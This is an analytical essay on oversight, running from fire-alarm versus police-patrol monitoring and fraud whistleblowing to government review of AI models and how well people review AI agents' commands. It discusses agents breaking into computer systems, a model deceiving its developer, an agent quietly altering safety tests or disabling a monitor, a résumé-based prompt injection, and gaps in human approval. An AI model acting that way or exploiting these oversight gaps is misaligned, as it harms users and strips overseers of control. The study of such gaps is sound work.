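### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz gave these two approaches their usual names in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper about the US Congress, which other scholars had accused of neglecting its duty to oversee federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work, on its own initiative, for violations of what legislators wanted. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. These include rights to see official documents,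 to comment on a proposed rule and to sue over it.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer to rely on complaints ("fire alarms") rather than their own inspections ("police patrols"), for reasons that apply to most busy overseers. A patrol covers only a small sample, so it misses most violations. It also uses time on conduct that is harmless or bothers nobody. A complaint directs attention to a harm that someone cares about, and the person complaining does much of the work of finding it. Congress may have been relying on alarms when critics, seeing few patrols, concluded that it was not overseeing the agencies at all.

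OSHA plans some inspections itself and also responds to complaints. It made 17,170 planned inspections in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority*. In 2025 it answered 30,887 complaints, and for nearly all of them it opened an inquiry within one working day or an inspection within five. These deadlines give complaints priority when staff are short. OSHA warns that with fewer employees, it may spend a larger share of its time responding to reports of severe injuries and other unplanned events. A regulator that loses inspectors can therefore keep answering complaints promptly while making far fewer planned inspections.

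That matters more because complaints don't cover the same ground as patrols. Someone has to notice a harm before they can complain about it. Workers notice a missing guard on a saw, but may not notice a solvent that causes cancer twenty years later. Tax evasion harms everyone, but too slightly for anyone to complain.

The person who notices a problem also has to be willing to report it. An employee who reports a boss risks losing their job, and the law against retaliation helps only if somebody enforces it in time. OSHA, which investigates retaliation claims, had cases pending for an average of 151 days in 2025. It acknowledges that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards. Underreporting of injuries is also widespread, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*, which gives the unions' estimate that 5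 million to 7.5 million work-related injuries and illnesses occur each year in private industry.

Complaints also tend to come late. Employers have to tell OSHA when a worker loses a limb or is hospitalized, which directs inspectors to dangerous workplaces, but only after someone has been hurt. The regulator then has to decide whether to act. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists knew much more about the procedures for raising alarms than about individual legislators' decisions to intervene. In 2025, OSHA made 3,444 inspections after reports of severe injuries and handled another 9,334 reports through rapid response investigations, in which it asks the employer to work out what went wrong and report back. In those cases, the report of an injury leads to another account from the employer OSHA oversees.

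Finally, alarms favour people who are organised. An industry association has lawyers who read every proposed rule, while the customers who would gain from a rule may not know it exists. McCubbins and Schwartz described what suits legislators, who want to hear from the voters and groups that can help or hurt them. An overseer who is supposed to serve everyone has more reason to worry about the people who don't complain.

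### When an alarm is worth believing

Overseers who cannot check every complaint have to decide which ones to believe. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) uses the word "sentinel" for the person who raises an alarm. Prendergast's model is one of two earlier models that show how a sentinel's interests can distort the signal. It concerns officials who grant or refuse benefits. People complain when an official wrongly refuses them, but not when an official wrongly pays them, much as students complain only about grades that are too low. An overseer who relies on these complaints will therefore not hear about the wrongful payments.

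In the second model, by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, judges on US appeals courts can dissent to alert the Supreme Court that their colleagues have departed from its doctrine. A judge with extreme views may also dissent over departures that the Court would rather leave alone. The Court may then start to ignore that judge's dissents, including ones it would have wanted to act on.

Both cases fit Holmström's informativeness principle. Suppose 10% of an agency's decisions are bad, and an interest group complains about 90% of the bad decisions and 30% of the good ones. Then 25% of the decisions it complains about are bad, so a complaint should raise the overseer's estimate that a decision is bad from 10% to 25%. If the group complains about 90% of good and bad decisions alike, only 10% of those are bad, so a complaint shouldn't change the overseer's estimate.

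Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, used formal models to work out when legislators can learn enough to control expert officials, and when delegating power to those officials amounts to giving it up. The answer depends on the incentives of whoever supplies the information. An overseer can learn from someone who wants the same outcome, or from someone with different aims if that person faces a penalty for lying or if speaking up takes enough effort that only people with a serious grievance do it.

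A penalty for lying can deter false complaints even if the overseer checks only some of them. Suppose a company would gain $20,000 if a regulator acted against its rival. Filing a complaint costs $2,000, and the regulator investigates 30% of complaints and acts on the rest without checking. A false complaint then succeeds 70% of the time and, without a penalty, earns the company $12,000 on average (0.7 × $20,000 − $2,000). If the regulator charges a $50,000 fine when a complaint fails an investigation, the expected fine is $15,000 (0.3 × $50,000), and the same false complaint loses $3,000 on average.

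But the fine also discourages honest people who might fail to prove their case. Suppose an honest complainant has a one in four chance of failing to prove the case if the regulator investigates, and so a 7.5% chance overall of paying the fine. The company would still expect to gain $12,750 from a true complaint, but a worker who values a safer workplace at $3,000 would expect to lose about $2,975 and so would not complain. As a result, the regulator hears mainly from those with a lot at stake.

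Regulators can avoid some of this trade-off when claims are easy to check. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections, a politician's challenger has a strong incentive to publicise the politician's failings. These warnings can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the politician can dismiss them as fake. Similarly, a complaint with a photograph or a shipping record takes less of a regulator's time than one that relies on the complainant's word.

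### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Data on fraud can test how well alarms work compared with patrols. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, and regulators of particular industries, such as energy or aviation, another 13%. Auditors exposed 10%, and the SEC, whose job includes policing this kind of fraud, exposed 7%.

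Dyck, Morse and Zingales explain the pattern by who has the facts and who gains from revealing them. Employees learn about a fraud in the course of their normal work, so finding it takes little extra effort. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their job significantly changed after revealing the fraud.

Money seems to make up for some of this. The US False Claims Act lets people sue on the government's behalf when a company has cheated it, and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Healthcare companies are especially exposed to such suits because the government pays for so much of their work. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare also differs from those industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The researchers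 found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 report covers 1,921 cases from around the world. Most involve employees stealing from their employer, whereas the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied mostly deceived investors.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
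|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 14% |
| Management review | 13% |
| External audit | 3% |

Just over half of the tips came from employees and about a third from customers or suppliers. The low figure for external auditors is limited evidence of poor auditing, because the median loss in these cases was $145,000, far too little to be material at a large company. The data also leave out any frauds that audits deter.

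### The frauds that nobody finds

Both studies count only detected frauds, so their percentages show how known frauds came to light, which can differ greatly from how well each method works. Suppose colleagues witness 600 out of 1,000 frauds. Tips expose 30% of the witnessed frauds, or 180, and audits expose another 60, or 6% of all the frauds. A researcher who studied the 240 detected cases would find that tips exposed three-quarters of them, and might conclude that companies should spend more on hotlines.

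Audits found only 24 of the 400 frauds that no colleague witnessed, so these frauds make up 40% of all cases but only 10% of the detected cases in the researcher's data. A hotline would not help find the other 376, because no colleague saw them. Detected cases overrepresent the kinds of fraud that existing methods find well.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later took up the harder question of how many frauds go undetected in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). Normally, researchers can observe only the share of firms caught committing fraud, which is the true share *p* multiplied by the chance of detection *d*. The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen offered a way to separate *p* from *d*. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud became public in 2001, and it stopped auditing public companies in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong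 reasons to examine the old accounts closely. Investors and journalists were also suspicious of those accounts.

Suppose that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, so that *p* was the same for both groups. If the extra scrutiny raised the chance of detection from *d* to *D*, the two groups' rates of detected fraud should differ in the ratio

*pd* / *pD* = *d* / *D*

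The true share *p* cancels out. As a made-up example, if researchers found fraud at 3% of other companies and 9% of Andersen's former clients, *d* would be a third of *D*. Since *D* cannot be higher than 100%, the normal chance of detection, *d*, could be at most a third.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. They estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%, and that fraud destroys 1.6% of share value each year. The true rate would be higher if even intense scrutiny missed some frauds.

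The method's main weakness is its assumption that Andersen's clients were typical. If Andersen was an unusually lax auditor, its clients might have committed more fraud, and the method would count the difference as better detection, making the estimate too high. To address this, the researchers compared the two groups before Andersen's collapse, but that comparison could only include frauds that somebody had found. Still, the difference between the groups would have to be very large to overturn the finding that most frauds go undetected in normal times.

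### What governments see before an AI model's release

Government oversight of AI developers is at an earlier stage than tax or safety oversight, and the main federal arrangement in the United States is voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the arrangement lets national security agencies examine the systems most capable of hacking but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

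Officials finished the detailed framework in August. It provides for tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but the government did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models it covered or who had access to it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). The secrecy also makes the examiners harder to oversee, because outsiders can't compare what they do with what they promised.

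People still disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed this as an open question shortly before officials finished the framework, and Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. In June the Commerce Department had used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned in July. After seeing this, a company may not feel free to refuse a request for access.

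Giving examiners access to models before release is a form of patrol, and it covers the models it reaches much more thoroughly than OSHA's inspections cover workplaces. Examiners can study the model itself, without relying on the developer's description, and can repeat a test as often as they like. This works well for finding out what a model is able to do. For example, if a model can break into a well-defended network, a skilled team with a few weeks has a reasonable chance of discovering it.

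Testing works much less well for questions about rare behaviour. Suppose examiners run 100,000 test sessions, would recognise any harmful one, and find none. By the rule of three, the rate of harmful sessions could still be as high as 0.003%, or 30,000 a month for a model that handles a billion sessions a month. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

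A check tied to a model's release date also comes too late to cover the developer's internal use, which can go on for months beforehand. The AI agents that broke into several companies' systems in the summer of 2026 did so while their developers were testing them. Early access to a finished model would not be enough for the government to learn how the developer had used it or what had gone wrong.

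### Incident reports and whistleblowers at AI developers

Incident-reporting rules fill part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include some cases where nobody has yet been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

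The largest developers must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is one of the few rules that covers what happens inside a laboratory before a model is released, though the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

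All of these duties depend on the developer noticing the incident and classifying it correctly. In California the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so there is no deadline for an incident that nobody at the company discovers. A developer can also decide in good faith that a strange episode during testing did not meet the legal definition. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, but only if it learns that there was something to report.

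Whistleblowers are the obvious check on those decisions. California's law makes the largest developers set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. It also forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, but only protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who finds evidence of the same danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report breaches of the law. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary protections were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The EU's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

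Neither set of rules offers a reward like the one that seems to have led so many healthcare employees to come forward. An AI researcher who speaks up may lose a very large salary and company shares, and would have to find another job in a small industry. Confidentiality agreements can also discourage people from speaking up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

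### Who would notice a harm inside a laboratory?

Whether anyone raises an alarm depends first on who could see the harm. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, that company has its own records and reasons to complain. But if an agent quietly alters the results of a safety test, or switches off a monitor on the developer's own network, there is no outside victim to notice it.

The people most likely to notice a problem are the developer's security staff and the researchers who work with the agent every day. Like the employees in the fraud data, they come across the evidence in their work and know enough to understand it. But there are few of them, and they all work for the party being overseen. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty, since their evidence against Altman came largely from insiders.

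An AI agent also leaves fewer witnesses than a dishonest executive, who usually needs colleagues to sign papers or move money. An agent can complete a long task alone, and if other agents check its work, there may be no employee who saw what happened. The transcript will often contain the evidence, but a person or an AI monitor has to read it and recognise the problem.

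## How well do people review the actions of AI agents?

People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time let most of the dangerous ones through, and they do worse as the number of requests grows. Anthropic reported the largest test in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would become the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. People also miss a lot in independent experiments, but how much varies widely with the task.

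### One dangerous command per tester

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked with an AI agent in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of its automated check, an AI monitor.

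The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's other counts are enough to complete the comparison.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, so adding their decisions would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise.

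Testers also got worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If it did not, some of the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly anyway.

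### How far the 13.6% figure applies

With so many testers, luck explains little of the result (the 95% confidence interval is about 11.5% to 15.7%). The source and setting of the test raise bigger doubts. Anthropic sells the product, and the result supported a change it was announcing. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a live system. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

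The experiment also measured only one kind of mistake. A reviewer who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones but would have been useless. A fair comparison of people with the automated check also requires the share of harmless commands that each blocked, which Anthropic does not give for the experiment.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could describe two very different groups of people. Every tester may have a 14% chance of catching any given command. If an agent attempted ten dangerous commands, each tester would then have a 77% chance of stopping at least one, assuming the chances were independent. Alternatively, 14% of testers may read every prompt while the rest read none, in which case the chance of stopping at least one stays at 14%. In the second case, a company could gain a lot by identifying its careful reviewers.

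Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, commented on Anthropic's results the next day. He readily accepted that people tire of confirming actions and that the automated check is the better approach, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists have studied similar failures since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated how long radar operators could keep watching for submarines. In experiments published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. Psychologists call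 this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

Fatigue can explain only a small part of the testers' failures in Anthropic's experiment. The share of dangerous commands they caught fell from 17% to 5%, which looks similar to the decline among Mackworth's volunteers. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and Mackworth's volunteers never did nearly as badly.

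Reviewers may miss dangerous commands because such commands are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They stopped looking sooner when tools were rare, though the tools were no harder to see.

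Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most such misses disappeared when people could take back their last answer. This suggests that people often press "no" from habit and notice the target a moment too late. Wolfe's group later found that with more realistic luggage pictures, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers. A developer who approves a command usually can't take the answer back, because the command runs immediately.

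Reading a command is different from searching a picture, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But if the effect does apply, reviewers may do even worse in ordinary work than in Anthropic's experiment, because every session in the experiment contained a dangerous command, while a developer may go weeks without seeing one.

People also check a machine less closely once they rely on it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of this research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes one of the main experiments, in which people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

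Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this complacency appears mainly when people have other work competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not cure it. Developers who use agents are in much the same position as the people in the simulator, since they do other work while running a system that is usually right.

### When bad actions are common

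People did much better in an experiment where bad actions were frequent and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

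That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, as the research on rare targets would predict. But other differences may matter more. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and participants spent only about two and a half minutes on all 18 decisions, so they had little time to get tired. The overreach was also milder than a destructive command. Only 12% of participants blocked an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% blocked a public post saying the user was travelling. People who approved the call may have noticed it was unrequested but not minded.

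Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to each participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

A third group set a rule beforehand for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the overreach came up for a decision, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel already protected, though Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

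People do worst when no prompt points them to the suspicious step. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, secretly compromised an agent and gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with it. In one task, a note hidden in a job applicant's résumé led the agent to favour that applicant. Only 8.6% of participants noticed a deception, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot risks from AI. Technical experts were often more easily fooled, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent.

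Sometimes people cannot detect a problem even if they read the approval prompt carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval laundering", where a user approves one action and the system carries out a different one.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many people click through by reflex. Many may well do so, but the high rate doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

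Suppose 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A careful reviewer might block all 10, along with 20 harmless commands that looked odd. A careless reviewer might block 30 harmless commands and none of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of the commands. To tell them apart, someone has to know which commands were dangerous. A tester can plant a dangerous command and check whether the reviewer blocks it.

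Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, so they do not simply accept whatever appears on the screen. The rejection rate doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands, since they may have more reason to reject a plan. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, whereas many commands do something routine, such as listing the files in a folder. A plan also comes up only once, while prompts to approve commands interrupt the work dozens of times.

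Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had set rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any command.

This lowers the share of commands that people see, as well as the share of dangerous ones they recognize. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions and people caught 13.6% of those they saw, prompts would stop at most about 10% of them (0.75 × 0.136). Rules that people write for themselves would reduce that share further.

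### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for serious harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

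Among flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions that used the automated check. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions get flagged as well as how many harmful ones there are. Suppose there are 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automated ones, and 63 of each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 automated ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both kinds are equally dangerous. The systems might flag more automated sessions because these run longer, for example, or because an attempt that the check blocked still looks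 suspicious.

Users also chose which kind of session to run. A developer working on a live database might keep manual approval on because the work is risky, which would make manual approval look more harmful than it is. The bias could run the other way if people used the automated check for their most ambitious tasks. Because sessions were not randomly assigned, the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, though it covers real work.

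### From approving every step to watching

As people gain experience with an agent, many stop approving each action and step in only when something seems wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

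Anthropic sees the increase in interruptions by experienced users as a change of strategy, from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. The Decoder, a news site about AI, was more sceptical, pointing out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Part of the increase may also result from approving fewer steps individually, since someone who answers every prompt can redirect the agent by refusing one and has less need to interrupt it.

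People seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the work done. The most common reason, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Danger was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

It is also harder to intervene in time when watching an agent that runs freely, because it may finish deleting a folder before anyone reads the line announcing it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

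Survey and interview findings differ on how many people monitor agents at all. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but 40% said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. They found that the developers rarely monitored agents while the agents were working, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, Microsoft, and they tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was less to watch.

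These developers put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing a plan with the agent and checking the finished work. To get through that last check, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning and its summary of changes for anything that looked wrong.
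- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer had released a feature written in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. But most of them recreate the problem directors have with board packs. The agent helped write the plan, wrote the summary and in some cases wrote the tests, so if it misunderstood the task, all three may contain the same mistake.

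### What developers say about their own care

People's descriptions of their own reviewing are hard to trust. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of the people asked about permissions said they paid close attention to them, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

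Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat a long record of approvals as a sign of what the user wants, because the user may have been tired or facing a deadline. Refusals can also be ambiguous. After one developer refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set.

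Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Even reading every line of the finished program would not show a developer that they had approved a command that copied a password file, because the command leaves no trace in the code.

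Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how long and how often people had used agents. For most types of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. The survey can't show what caused these differences, and its participants were volunteers, many recruited through social media.

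Developers who inspected diffs, which give reviewers specific line-by-line code changes to check, were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review.

### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Developers have more time to review finished code than a command that is waiting to run, but often nobody seems to look. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents, and 16% were reviewed with visible human involvement. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that people reviewed could be higher.

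When people review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more problems.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated these two explanations by keeping the code the same. They showed 32 software practitioners code written by people, and labelled each passage as AI-written for some participants but not for others. An eye tracker showed that participants looked at labelled passages longer, by up to 60% for more complex code.

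The length of participants' eye movements, which indicates how closely someone is reading, did not change. Most participants also said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. Khojah and colleagues put faults in the code but did not measure how many of them participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

People miss faults that an AI reviewer could find. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of a set of bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the code.

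*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes several security experiments with mixed results on how far developers rely on AI when it is wrong. Perry and colleagues found that, among 47 participants, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences among 58 people on a single task, and Asare and colleagues found that an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure method of protecting data. Warnings did not overcome the participants' reliance on the chatbot's advice.

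## How many cases should be passed up to a person?

Escalation means passing a case up to someone with more authority, time or knowledge. It makes sense only if the harm that person is likely to prevent outweighs the time and effort of reviewing the case. Reviewers also miss more as requests pile up, so sending them every case can let more dangerous cases through than sending them a well-chosen subset. Escalation therefore needs a rule for which cases to leave out.

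### Management by exception

Managers faced this problem long before computers. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1911), an American engineer who studied factories, describes the head of a large business swamped by letters and reports. The manager initials each one, believing that this keeps him in close touch with the work. Taylor instead recommended the "exception principle", under which managers receive only short summaries that compare results with past averages or set standards. An assistant first goes through even these summaries and points out the unusually good and bad results.

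This saves a lot of time, but it finds only what differs from the average. If every machine in a factory gets slightly worse each month, the average falls too and no machine stands out. The manager also depends on the assistant's choice of exceptions, much as a director depends on whoever summarizes the board pack.

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) presents an economic model of a similar arrangement. Learning to solve a problem takes effort, and so does finding someone who already knows the answer. Production workers therefore learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. A specialist spends time on every question, even one they can't answer, so one specialist can support many workers only if each worker rarely asks.

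Suppose a specialist can answer 80 questions a week, working 40 hours and spending half an hour on each. Ten workers who each face 40 problems a week have 400 in total, so they must solve at least 80% without the specialist's help. Ten AI agents that each face 400 problems a week have 4,000 in total, so they must solve at least 98% without help.

In Garicano's model, workers learn less and ask more when communication becomes easier, and they ask less when learning becomes easier. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reports that early empirical research supported many of the main predictions of such models. But the workers in the model know when they can't solve a problem. A worker or AI agent that is confidently wrong does not ask, so an overseer also needs an estimate of how risky each action is.

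### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that an action is dangerous, *H* the harm it would then do, *d* the reviewer's recognition rate and *c* the cost of a review. If the action waits for the reviewer's answer, escalation is worthwhile when

*p* · *H* · *d* > *c*

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents on average. Suppose a dangerous command would do $50,000 of damage, a review takes $2 of a developer's time, and *d* is 0.14, as in the earlier examples. If the chance of danger is 1 in 1,000, a review prevents $7 of harm on average and is worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it prevents only $0.70 of harm, which is less than the review costs.

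A case should go to this reviewer if its chance of being dangerous is above about 1 in 3,500. For a reviewer who recognised every danger, the threshold would be 1 in 25,000. So the worse reviewers are at recognising danger, the fewer cases they should see, although people often respond to poor reviewing by asking for more of it.

Computer scientists call a similar rule the reject option. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. If declining costs a fraction *c* of what a wrong answer costs, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of a given category is between *c* and 1 − *c*. For example, if either kind of mistake costs $10 and a perfect reviewer costs $2, *c* is 0.2, and cases between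 20% and 80% should go to the reviewer. Beyond either end of that range, the exact probability does not matter, so the classifier should make the same decision at 88% as at 96%.

Wrongly allowing a dangerous action costs far more than wrongly blocking a harmless one. If blocking a harmless command costs $100 in lost work, allowing a dangerous one costs $50,000, and each review costs $2, a reviewer who never makes mistakes should see every command whose chance of being dangerous is between 0.004% and 98%. An agent that asked only when the chance was near 50% would let through many commands that should have been reviewed.

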